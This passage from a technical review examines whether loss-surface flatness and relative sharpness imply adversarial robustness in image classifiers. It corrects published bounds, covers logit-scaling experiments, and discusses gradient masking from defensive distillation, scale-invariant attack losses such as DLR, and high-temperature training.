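When squared error compares the raw logits with the target, its Hessian in the logits is the constant matrix (2/k)I, whatever the model predicts (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026, *Too Sharp, Too Sure*). The confidence factor therefore drops out, and relative sharpness becomes 2‖w‖²‖φ‖². *Flatland* (2026) proves that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with this loss is at least 1/k, or 0.1 for ten classes. Measured with this loss, κ would fall along an attack path only if the features shrank.

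Soft targets are the main exception that Walter and colleagues name. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target of 1 for the true class with about 0.91 and gives each of nine other classes 0.01. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted probability pⱼ of one of those other classes is then 0.01/pⱼ², which grows without limit as pⱼ approaches zero, so the second condition fails.

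But only the proof fails with soft targets, and the curvature still goes to zero as predictions become confident. With targets q, the cross-entropy loss is log Σexp(zⱼ) − Σqⱼzⱼ. The targets appear only in the term that is linear in the logits, so they change the gradient, p − q, but not the Hessian, diag(p) − ppᵀ. The proof fails because it bounds two parts of the second derivative separately. With soft targets, neither part goes to zero, but they cancel each other.

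Label smoothing does change the confidence a model is trained toward. A model that matches the smoothed targets exactly has a confidence of 0.91 and a confidence factor of 0.17, so the curvature of its surface at clean images stays well away from zero. An attack could still reach a flat region by making the model more confident than the smoothed targets.

### Confidence and curvature during training

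Scaling up the last-layer weights widens all the gaps between logits, which makes the model more confident. Multiplying these weights by α increases ‖w‖² by a factor of α², but the confidence factor eventually shrinks exponentially. This decay outpaces the quadratic growth, so κ goes to zero as α grows, as Walter and colleagues prove in a second lemma. For the clean image in the table, doubling the weights cuts κ to about a twelfth without changing the prediction.

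Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, had described this effect for ordinary training, using the Hessian without the factor for weight size. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, usually helps a network generalise. It also makes the model less certain on the training data by keeping the weights small, which should make the minimum sharper. Granziol tested this on handwritten digits with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network's last layer with pixels as its features. As the penalty rose from 0 to 0.0005, accuracy on held-out digits rose from 93.5% to 94.1%, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 15.8.

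The pixels are the same in every run, so only the probabilities can change the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The average eigenvalue rose by 0.0039, which is more than the penalty's own curvature can explain. The clearly sharper model was also slightly more accurate.

Morosini and colleagues tested how closely curvature follows calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers. Throughout training, they tracked the expected calibration error and the largest eigenvalue of the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

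On the training data, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. On test data, it was at least 0.96 for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and sharpness-aware minimisation, but only 0.15 for the optimiser AdamW. For Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of updates across directions, it was −0.10, with a spread of 0.28 between learning rates, so there was no clear relation.

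The formula for the Hessian accounts for both results. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, its calibration error is the average of 1 − c, and the curvature in the logits is at most twice that, so more confidence lowers both. On a misclassified test image, more confidence still lowers the curvature but worsens the calibration. Morosini and colleagues attribute Muon's result to this kind of overconfidence on test images.

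The mismatch is greatest when an attack succeeds. If accuracy is 0% and the model's confidence is close to 1, the calibration error is close to its maximum of 1, while the curvature in the logits is almost zero. A model that is right every time with the same confidence has the same low curvature but almost no calibration error.

Morosini and colleagues also tested whether seeking flatness improves calibration. Sharpness-aware minimisation kept curvature lower than standard training did, but calibration error on the training data peaked at a similar level and then fell more slowly. With the Muon optimiser, calibration error peaked much lower, although the surface did not stay flat throughout. This fits the view that confidence drives both curvature and calibration error, and that lowering curvature by other means does little to improve calibration. Morosini and colleagues used networks with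 only two hidden layers in this comparison and did not measure curvature along attacks.

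## Whether flatness guarantees a safe radius around an input

A model can be confidently wrong in a flat region of the loss surface, so flatness does not show that a prediction is right. Flatness could still be useful at a correctly classified image if it guaranteed that no attack within some distance could raise the loss much. Walter and colleagues tried to prove this guarantee in their second paper. Opazo showed that the proof leaves out the slope of the loss, and gave a counterexample and a replacement.

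### Turning a pixel change into a loss bound

By the limit given earlier, when an image moves by at most δ, its features change by an amount Δ, relative to their own length, that is at most Cδ/r. Here C is the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers and r is the minimum feature length.

This has the same effect on the logits as a change of length Δ‖w‖ in the last-layer weights, by the identity that Petzka and colleagues use.

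A Taylor expansion then estimates the loss at the changed weights from its derivatives at w. For a loss ℓ, Walter and colleagues obtain

rise in loss ≤ Δ‖w‖‖∇ℓ‖ + (κ/2)Δ² + (kdC³/24)Δ³,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient in the last-layer weights, k is the number of classes and d the number of features. The middle term contains relative sharpness because the curvature in any one direction is at most the trace of the Hessian. It therefore covers the attacker's best direction as well as the random directions that Petzka and colleagues averaged over. The last term limits how much the curvature can change along the way. It contains C³ because, if no image is longer than 1, the features can't be much longer than C.

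Proposition 8 of the paper drops the slope term and replaces Δ with its limit Cδ/r:

rise in loss ≤ (C²κ/2r²)δ² + (kdC⁶/24r³)δ³.

It assumes cross-entropy loss, images of length at most 1, features of length at least r, a Lipschitz constant C for the earlier layers, and weights that are "at a minimum". The last assumption is meant to justify dropping the slope.

### Solving for the radius

Proposition 9 turns the bound round. Given a tolerance τ for the rise in loss, it asks how far the image can move before the bound exceeds τ. The largest permitted feature change solves

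(κ/2)Δ² + (kdC³/24)Δ³ = τ,

and the radius in the image is δ = rΔ/C. The left side grows steadily from zero as Δ grows, so there is exactly one positive solution.

When κ is large, the squared term dominates and

δ ≈ (r/C)√(2τ/κ).

As κ goes to zero, only the cubic term remains, and the radius approaches a finite ceiling,

δ = (r/C)(24τ/(kdC³))^(1/3).

The table gives solutions for ten classes, 512 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and C = r = 1, in which case δ and Δ are equal.

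| κ | Radius from both terms | Radius from the squared term alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
| 0 | 0.078 | no limit |

By this formula, making an already flat network flatter increases the radius only slightly. Reducing κ from 1,000 to 100 almost triples the radius, while reducing it from 10 to zero adds only about a tenth.

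The October 2025 preprint makes a mistake when it solves the equation. To leave Δ³ on its own, one has to divide every term by kdC³/24, which gives Δ² the coefficient 12κ/(kdC³). The preprint has this coefficient upside down, and it divides τ by κ/2 instead of by kdC³/24. It also misstates a constant in Cardano's formula, the standard solution for cubic equations, with a 9 in place of 27. The result is a radius that behaves like

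τ^(1/3)/(Cκ^(1/3)) + rkdC²/κ.

This formula can't be right, because its second term does not contain τ and would therefore guarantee a positive radius even at zero tolerance. Both terms also grow without limit as κ goes to zero, whereas the same proposition gives a finite ceiling, which is the correct solution of the original equation.

The mistake affects the estimate of how much flatness increases the safe radius. According to the preprint, the radius grows with the cube root of 1/κ, so doubling it requires an eightfold cut in sharpness. The equation gives a square root when curvature dominates, so a fourfold cut is enough. When the radius is already near its ceiling, no cut in sharpness can double it.

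Walter and colleagues say that the bound is "not intended as practically tight guarantees", and a rough calculation supports this. If colour images are scaled so that none is longer than 1, an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 of its range moves an image by up to 0.031. Since r can't be much larger than C, the ceiling for the network in the table is at most about 0.078/C, which is smaller than the attack's 0.031 when C exceeds about 2.5.

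C is also hard to find. Walter and colleagues say that a Lipschitz constant for a whole network is too coarse to be meaningful, and that one for the neighbourhood of a single input is intractable to estimate accurately. Training a network to have a small constant often lowers its accuracy on clean images.

### The missing slope

Opazo shows that neither meaning of "at a minimum" justifies dropping the slope. The slope would be zero if the weights minimised the loss of the single image under attack, but cross-entropy with softmax has no such minimum at finite weights, because more confidence in the true class always lowers the loss. Proposition 9 instead assumes that the weights minimise the average loss over a dataset. In that case the slopes average to zero over the dataset, but the slope at any one image need not be zero.

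The counterexample uses the three training examples described earlier, which share the input x = 1 and have labels 1, 1 and 0. The model's only feature is x itself. The logit for class 0 is always zero, and the logit for class 1 is x log 2. At x = 1, the model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which minimises the average loss.

For an example with label 1, moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss from log(1 + 2⁻¹) to log(1 + 2^(−0.99)), an increase of 0.00232. The bound in Proposition 8 is 0.000011, which is more than 200 times too small. The slope accounts for nearly all of the difference. At x = 1 the loss rises by 0.231 per unit that x falls, so a fall of 0.01 adds about 0.00231. With the slope term restored, the original Taylor bound is about 0.0033, which is larger than the actual increase.

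Because the bound is false, the radius derived from it is too large. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published expression gives a safe radius of 0.0299, but an input change of 0.01 already has an effect 23 times the tolerance.

The same example also breaks the guarantee when the tolerance is large enough for the label to change. The loss starts at 0.405 and can rise by 0.288 before it reaches log 2, where the two classes tie. If r only has to hold at the clean input, which is all the proof needs, Proposition 8 gives a safe radius of 1.18 for that tolerance, but the prediction changes once x falls below zero, at a distance of 1.

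If the slope is not exactly zero, a bound made only of squared and cubic terms fails for small enough steps, whatever its constants. Halving a step halves the slope's contribution but divides the squared term by four and the cubic term by eight, so the slope's contribution eventually exceeds the other two combined.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. With two classes, let q be the probability the model gives to the wrong class. The slope in the logits has length √2·q, and the confidence factor in κ is about 2q when q is small. As the model becomes more confident, both shrink at the same rate, so the slope term stays larger than the curvature term for every Δ below about √2/(‖w‖‖φ‖), however small q is.

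### The test on trained networks

A one-feature model can exaggerate how much an omission matters in practice, so Opazo measured the effect on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For 2,048 test images per network, Opazo moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then compared the actual rise in loss with the curvature term κΔ²/2.

| Feature change Δ | Network–image pairs above the curvature term | Median ratio of slope term to curvature term |
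|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 |

The ratio of the slope's effect to the curvature's falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in the step, as the algebra predicts. Even when the features move by a hundredth of their length, the slope matters about as much as the curvature. For a loss tolerance of 0.10, the radius computed from curvature alone failed for 24.43% of the 10,240 pairs, meaning that the loss rose by more than 0.10.

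The test shows that curvature alone poorly predicts how the loss of a trained network responds to small changes, but it does not measure how often Proposition 8 itself would fail on a ResNet. It leaves out the cubic term, which grows with the cube of C and could be large enough in a real network to make up for the missing slope at all but the smallest steps. It also changes the features directly, and an attacker who can only change pixels may be unable to produce the same change.

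### The missing weight size

The cubic term has a separate flaw that restoring the slope does not fix. The proof bounds the Taylor remainder as though the weights moved by Δ, but they move by Δ‖w‖. A valid cubic term therefore has to grow with ‖w‖³, but the published one does not contain the weights.

A model with two classes and two features shows the consequence. The inputs are points at distance 1 from the origin and are used directly as features, so C = r = 1. The logit of the true class is 200 times the first coordinate, and the other logit is zero. At the clean input (0.1, 0.995), the true class's logit is higher by 20, the loss is about two billionths, and κ is 0.00016, which indicates extreme flatness.

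Moving the input by 0.2 to (−0.1, 0.995) makes the wrong class lead by 20 and raises the loss to 20. The published bound, with the slope term included, allows a rise of 0.0013. For a tolerance of 0.1, the radius equation gives 0.84, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10.

The ceiling is therefore not a valid guarantee in general. In a real network, the factor kd and the powers of C may still make the cubic term large enough, so the resulting radius may be safe, but the proof does not establish this.

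### Adding one vector to every row

Opazo also objects that the row shift described earlier changes κ but not the predictions. For example, if two classes have weight rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an image has features (2, 1), the logits are 2 and 1. Adding (3, 3) to both rows gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the logits become 11 and 10. Both logits rise by 9, so the probabilities remain 0.73 and 0.27. But ‖w‖² rises from 2 to 50, so κ rises 25-fold.

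Such a shift makes the radius depend on how the network is stored. When curvature dominates, a 25-fold increase in κ divides the radius by five. On the five ResNets, Opazo chose shifts that multiplied the curvature term by 100 but changed the probabilities and losses by less than one part in a trillion.

This objection is less damaging than the missing slope. Subtracting the average row from every row gives the smallest κ that any shift can produce, and that value is still a valid upper bound on the full relative flatness. Any other shift gives a larger κ and therefore a smaller radius, which makes a valid guarantee weaker but not false.

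Ordinary training also keeps the effect small. The cross-entropy gradient never changes the average row, because the entries of p − e_y sum to zero, and weight decay steadily shrinks that row. In the five ResNets, κ started 10% to 12% above its centred value and moved towards that value during training.

Centring removes the ambiguity but does not make κ a close approximation of the full relative flatness. In small transformers that Opazo trained on modular arithmetic, the centred value was still 103 to 108 times as large.

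### A bound that holds

Opazo's replacement keeps the slope and uses only differences between weight rows, which a common shift cannot affect. Let g be the length of the loss gradient in the features, D the largest distance between any two rows of w, and s the distance that the features move. Then

rise in loss ≤ gs + (D²/8)s².

The squared term comes from a limit on the curvature of the loss. In any direction through feature space, the curvature equals the variance of the rows' components in that direction, with each class's row weighted by the model's probability for that class. These components span a range of at most D, so their variance is at most D²/4. This limit holds everywhere in feature space, so the bound needs no cubic term, no minimum and no lower limit on feature length.

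Setting the right side equal to τ gives a safe distance in feature space of

2τ / (g + √(g² + D²τ/2)).

Dividing this by C gives a safe distance in the image, so the difficulty of finding C remains.

In the one-feature counterexample, the safe distance for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from the published 0.0299 to 0.00043, almost exactly the distance at which the loss reaches that tolerance. For the tolerance of 0.288 that protects the label, the formula gives 0.99, just short of the true distance of 1. On the ResNets, the bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was close for tiny steps, with a median of 1.04 times the actual rise in loss, but was 38 times the rise when the features moved by a hundredth of their length.

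Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of December 2026.

The new bound does not depend on local flatness, because it uses the same curvature term, D²/8, for every image. Only the slope differs from image to image. The curvature term is large enough to cover a tie between two classes, even where the model is certain, so the bound is very cautious for confident predictions. In the model with a weight of 200, it gives a safe distance of 0.0045 for a tolerance of 0.1, but the loss does not rise by 0.1 until the input has moved by 0.089.

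### Keeping flatness in a valid bound

Flatness can stay in the bound if the slope stays too and the curvature is allowed to grow fast enough. Let R = Ds, the most that a step of length s can change the gap between any two logits. Along the step, the third derivative of the loss is the third central moment of the same row components, which is at most R times their variance. The curvature can therefore grow by at most a factor of e^R, and integrating twice gives

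rise in loss ≤ Δ‖w‖‖∇ℓ‖ + κΔ² · (e^R − R − 1)/R².

For small R, the last factor is close to ½, so the bound contains the same squared term as the original argument. In the model with a weight of 200, this bound gives a safe distance of 0.085, close to the true 0.089 and about 19 times Opazo's value. The original idea is therefore partly right, because low curvature and a small slope at a correctly classified image together limit how fast the loss can rise as the features move.

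Walter and colleagues conclude from their bound that confident predictions are locally more robust than uncertain ones. The corrected bound supports this for correct predictions, because confidence makes both the slope and the curvature small. For a confident but wrong prediction, κ is just as low, but the steep slope for the true label makes the bound much looser.

### Local but not global

Walter and colleagues summarise their result as "flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness". "Local" means that a measurement at one image gives a bound on the loss in some region around it. The region's size varies between images, and the result does not guarantee that it is as large as the perturbation budget.

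The guarantee fades with distance because of the factor e^R. In a two-class model with a logit gap of 6.9, as in the earlier example, a step large enough to close the gap has R of at least 6.9. This allows the curvature to grow by a factor of about 1,000, more than enough to reach its peak at the decision boundary. The surface can therefore go from very flat to as sharp as possible within the distance needed to change the label, and measuring κ at the clean image does not rule this out.

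That distance in pixels depends mostly on C, which last-layer sharpness doesn't measure. Suppose two networks have the same last layer and give a clean image the same features, but one network's features move ten times as far per unit of change in the image. Both networks have the same κ at that image, but the guaranteed radius is a tenth as large for the more sensitive one.

Walter and colleagues call a model robust over a dataset only if it is robust at every example in it, so the radius for the dataset is that of its least robust example. A low average κ can't guarantee such a radius, because individual images can still have a high κ. Among 10,000 images with an average κ of 10, one could have a κ of 100,000 if all the others had zero. Even a guarantee for every image in the dataset would cover only the regions around those images, and a new image could lie outside all of them.

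Walter and colleagues add that, for robustness to extend beyond a local neighbourhood, the loss must curve sharply away from the data manifold, the set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel values. The evidence for this comes from experiments in which the loss stays almost constant for some distance and then rises steeply. Propositions 8 and 9 do not prove it.

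## Experiments that flatten a network without changing its predictions

In the experiments where the loss stays level and then climbs steeply, Walter and colleagues multiply the last-layer weights w of a trained network by a positive number s and leave everything else unchanged.

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Every input therefore keeps its predicted label, so the scaled network is exactly as robust as the original by the label-based definition.

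Multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive number s leaves the predictions unchanged only if the layer has no biases (constants added to the logits) or if s multiplies the biases too. Suppose two classes have logits of 1.0 and 0.9 before biases of 0 and 0.2 are added. At s = 1, the final logits are 1.0 and 1.1, so the network predicts the second class. If s = 10 multiplies only the weights, the final logits are 10 and 9.2, and the network predicts the first class.

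### A basin with a steep edge

Scaling does change the model's confidence, and with it the loss. For two classes, let M be the margin, the logit of the true class minus that of the wrong class in the unscaled network. (This is the gap m of the earlier sections with its sign reversed.) The loss of the scaled network is

L = log(1 + exp(−sM)).

| Margin M | Loss at s = 1 | Loss at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
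| 1 | 0.313 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.007 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −0.1 | 0.744 | 5.007 |

In the original network, the loss rises gradually as the margin shrinks. At s = 50, the loss stays below 0.007 until the margin has shrunk by nine tenths, then rises steeply around the point where the margin reaches zero.

The second derivative of this loss with respect to M is s²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Raising s from 1 to 50 reduces it from 0.20 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a margin of 1, but increases it from 0.25 to 625 at a margin of 0, where the classes tie. The surface therefore becomes flatter around the clean image and much sharper at the decision boundary.

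Relative sharpness, κ, contains the same factor, because ‖w‖² grows in proportion to s². It peaks where s times the size of the margin is about 2.4, so for an image close to a tie, κ rises before it falls as s increases. With a margin of 0.5, κ is about seven times as large at s = 5 as at s = 1.

Images with small margins can dominate an average. Take 99 images with a margin of 8 and one with a margin of 0.02. Going from s = 1 to s = 100, the mean of s²p(1 − p) rises from 0.003 to 10.5, although 99 of the images have become almost perfectly flat. Walter and colleagues plot average sharpness over the test images and treat larger scales as flatter. The Hessian trace alone should fall as the scale grows, but κ computed with the scaled weights falls only if almost no test image lies near a tie.

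### Loss along fixed attack paths

In their first experiment, Walter and colleagues ran a deliberately weak PGD attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack took 25 steps of length 0.001 and could move an image by at most 0.025 in L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a distance of up to 1.74, about 70 times as far. The network still classified 90.33% of test images correctly after the attack (its robust accuracy), compared with about 93% of clean images.

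The group then computed the loss along these paths for copies of the network with s between 0.25 and 50. They used the same images for every copy, so the differences between copies can't be due to a failure of the attack.

As s increased, the loss typically rose less between the clean image and the end of the path, and at large scales the rise was close to zero. This follows from the formula, because most images never crossed the decision boundary. For one example image, the loss at s = 0.5 rose from the first step. At s = 50 it stayed almost constant across what Walter and colleagues call a basin, then climbed abruptly from a "take-off point". Their plot rescales the curves to fit one axis, which hides how much higher the loss climbs at large scales. At s = 50, the loss is already 50 when the wrong class leads by one logit before scaling.

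Under the loss-based definition with a small tolerance, the basin makes the network look more robust as s grows. If the margin starts at 1 and the loss may rise by 0.1, the margin can shrink by 0.33 at s = 1 and by 0.95 at s = 50. With a tolerance of 1, the permitted change falls from 2.00 to 1.01. For both tolerances, the permitted change approaches 1 as s grows, which is the change at which the label flips. Scaling therefore makes the loss-based definition agree with the label-based one but doesn't increase the distance an attacker has to cover. The corrected theoretical radius from the previous section is subject to the same limit.

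Take-off points differed between images. Walter and colleagues found that images with low sharpness in the original network had wider basins, and they take this as evidence that flatness increases robustness locally. A simpler explanation is that sharpness and basin width both depend on the margin. A large margin makes the model confident, which lowers κ, and an attack needs more steps to cross it, so sharpness can predict basin width without causing it. The widths were also measured only up to 25 steps, so they don't distinguish between images that had not taken off by then.

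The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Walter and colleagues don't explain why, but with 100 classes the model can spread its probability over many of them, so low confidence is a less reliable sign that the decision boundary is near.

They repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using 50 steps and a budget of 0.5. The basins had the same shape but were wider by a factor they put at 20, which is the ratio of the two budgets. Despite its wider basins, this network had slightly more last-layer curvature than the ordinary one (a Hessian trace of 1.0, compared with 0.6) because it was less confident.

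### Networks that PGD cannot attack

In the second experiment, Walter and colleagues attacked the scaled networks themselves, running the standard ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 on ResNet-18 for values of s from 1 to 100. Robust accuracy rose from 0% at s = 1 to 93% at s = 100, which equals the accuracy on clean images. Yet the adversarial examples made at s = 1 fooled every scaled copy 100% of the time. This was guaranteed, because all the copies give the same label to every image.

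Walter and colleagues explain the failed attacks by saying that "without curvature the optimization cannot succeed". This can't be the reason, because a surface with no curvature and a steady slope is easy to climb. What PGD lost was the slope. For two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = s(1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_true),

where the logits are those of the unscaled network. The factor s(1 − p) is tiny when the model is confident, but it is always positive, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. With exact arithmetic, PGD would therefore take the same steps at every s.

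In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 once sM exceeds about 17, and the probability of the wrong class rounds to exactly 0 once sM exceeds about 104. At s = 100, both probabilities round this way when the margin M is slightly above 1. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack doesn't change the image.

Across these networks, lower sharpness correlates closely with higher measured robust accuracy. Walter and colleagues interpret this as evidence that last-layer geometry carries through to the input, but stress that the scaled networks are not truly robust. The multiplier s causes the variation in both measurements but does not change true robustness.

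### Defensive distillation

The same effect was once mistaken for a defence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation, which uses a temperature T to divide the logits before the softmax. A first network, trained at a high temperature, labels the training data with its probabilities. A second network of the same size trains on those labels at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1. On one network, the success rate of their attack fell from 95% to below 0.5%, and they reported that the gradients used by the attack shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

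*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that defensive distillation saturates the softmax, which leaves its gradients close to zero. During training, the logits are divided by a temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times as large and keeps them when the division is removed. At T = 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Carlini and Wagner modified an existing attack to divide the logits by T again before computing gradients, and changed its rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network classify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a class chosen in advance, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network.

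In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two authors followed this with stronger attacks, which fooled distilled networks on every image they tried. For digits, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to an adversarial example. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them confidently enough.

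Distillation may still have made the network somewhat more robust. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed for a targeted attack rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Dividing the logits by T also didn't make the fast gradient sign method work again, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* doesn't explain why. Distillation retrains all the layers, so it can move the decision boundary, which multiplying by s can't do.

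These failures are cases of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at the ICLR conference that year and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They list numerical instability as one cause of unusable gradients, along with randomness and very deep computation.

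Athalye and colleagues also give warning signs, such as attacks that don't use gradients doing better than attacks that do, or a direct attack that doesn't reach 100% success even with an unlimited budget. The scaled ResNets clearly show the first sign, since examples carried over from s = 1 always work while direct attacks at s = 100 almost never do. They should show the second too, because a larger budget doesn't help an attack whose steps are all zero.

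### Attack losses unaffected by scale

An evaluator can remove this kind of masking by making the attack independent of the size of the logits. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

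Choosing a constant for each network is awkward, so they proposed a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has logit 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the value is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 50 gives −100/200, again −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. Relative sharpness, by contrast, does change when s multiplies the logits, although the predicted label stays the same.

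The loss that Carlini and Wagner used, the largest other logit minus z_y, avoids the softmax but still grows with s. Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradients too. Across 43 models, attacks using this loss gave robust accuracies up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. Croce and Hein combined a DLR attack with three others in AutoAttack, which has become a standard test. One of these, FAB, uses differences between logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that FAB's output is the same for every positive s.

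*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but first rescales the logits to set the gap between the largest two. An earlier version of the method divides the logits by this gap, which makes it 1 for every image. With two classes, the less likely one then always has a probability of 0.27, which is large enough to avoid rounding problems. The 2025 paper instead chooses the gap that minimises a bound on the relative rounding error. For two classes this gap is about 1.28, where the useful part of the gradient is only about 4% larger than at 1, so most of the benefit comes from removing the original scale of the logits. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks than with ordinary cross-entropy or DLR on digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

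### Training at a high temperature

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) revived training at a high temperature and testing at T = 1, without the distillation step. Walter and colleagues cite the work as reaching similar conclusions about confidence and robustness. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

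| Training temperature | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at T = 1 avoids weakening the gradients. But if training at T = 100 makes the logits much larger, as it did in defensive distillation, the gradients vanish at T = 1. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between temperatures of 10 and 30 looks more like a numerical cut-off than a gradual gain in robustness. Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the models don't resist targeted attacks.

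Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack roughly doubled, from 19% on the ordinary network to 37%, which suggests that part of the gain could be real. However, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so Carlini–Wagner was the weaker attack there, and the 37% is only an upper limit on robustness. Running PGD after dividing the logits by the training temperature would directly test whether the gain is real.

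Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They scaled up the logits of a trained film-review classifier, which left its predictions unchanged but raised its accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 20.4% to 59.3%. They then chose a temperature that restored sensible confidence, attacked that version, and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident model, whose accuracy fell to 20.5%. Several of their attacks use only the model's output probabilities, so saturation can hide useful information even from an attacker who never computes a gradient.

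Raina and colleagues then trained classifiers at temperature T = 200 and corrected the confidence in the same way before attacking. Accuracy under the word-replacement attack was 31.5%, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training, while accuracy on clean text fell by one percentage point. They suggest that high-temperature training helps by pushing the logits further apart. Larger logits alone can't explain a gain that remains after recalibration, so the training must also have changed how the model separates the classes.

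### Separating scale from learned features

Multiplying the last layer by a constant s isolates the effect of logit size, because the features, the decision boundary and the accuracy stay fixed. This shows that the loss can become almost perfectly flat at most clean images without the network becoming any harder to fool. It doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the slope of the loss and the network's confidence change too.

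These experiments can't settle whether training for flatness makes a network more robust, because training can change the features and move the decision boundary. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measures flatness over a neighbourhood that grows with each layer's weights, so enlarging one layer and shrinking the next doesn't affect the result. This answers the objection of Dinh and colleagues, which concerns rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But multiplying only the last layer changes the probabilities and therefore the loss, so flatness remains ambiguous even after correcting for weight size. To compare trained networks fairly, one would first bring them to similar confidence, for example by choosing a temperature for each, and then attack them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of their outputs.

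## Standard, adversarially trained and flat-minimum models compared

Comparing networks trained in different ways is a fairer test of whether flatness and robustness go together than rescaling the last layer, because training can move the decision boundary and rescaling can't. Researchers can measure the flatness of networks trained for robustness, and attack networks trained for flatness.

Adversarial training, the main method of the first kind, repeats two steps. It first uses a PGD attack on the current network to turn a batch of training images into adversarial examples within a chosen budget. It then takes an ordinary training step, changing the weights to lower the loss on those examples. The robust loss is the average loss after an attack. The robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies before or after the attack.

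### Attack paths after adversarial training

Walter and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, with adversarial training budgets from 0 (ordinary training) to 8/255. They attacked each version twice, with 20 PGD steps at a budget of 12/255 and with 50 steps at 24/255, and computed relative sharpness during each attack.

Under the weaker attack, sharpness in the networks trained at up to 3/255 rose and then fell, as in the ordinary network, but the fall began later. The delay was longer at 4/255 and 5/255. In networks trained above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions until the attack ended. Under the stronger attack, the images reached flat regions in these more robust networks too. The group concludes that adversarial training "simply pushes the uncanny valley further away".

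The confidence factor in κ explains this pattern. Suppose that, on a clean image, a two-class network's logit for the true class is 3 higher than its logit for the wrong class, and that an attack with a budget of 12/255 can shift this gap by 4. The wrong class then leads by 1, where the curvature with respect to the gap is still 79% of its peak. If doubling the budget doubles the shift to 8, the wrong class leads by 5 and the curvature is below 3% of its peak. In an ordinary network, by contrast, images cross the high-curvature region within a few steps.

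A high mean sharpness at the end of the weaker attack is also harder to interpret than a low one. An attack on an ordinary network changes the predicted label of nearly every image, so the final mean describes misclassified images. Adversarially trained networks still classify many attacked images correctly. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele report a robust error of 62.8% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which leaves more than a third of the images correctly classified. The mean in the sweep therefore probably combines correct but uncertain predictions with wrong but uncertain ones, and the published curves don't separate the two groups.

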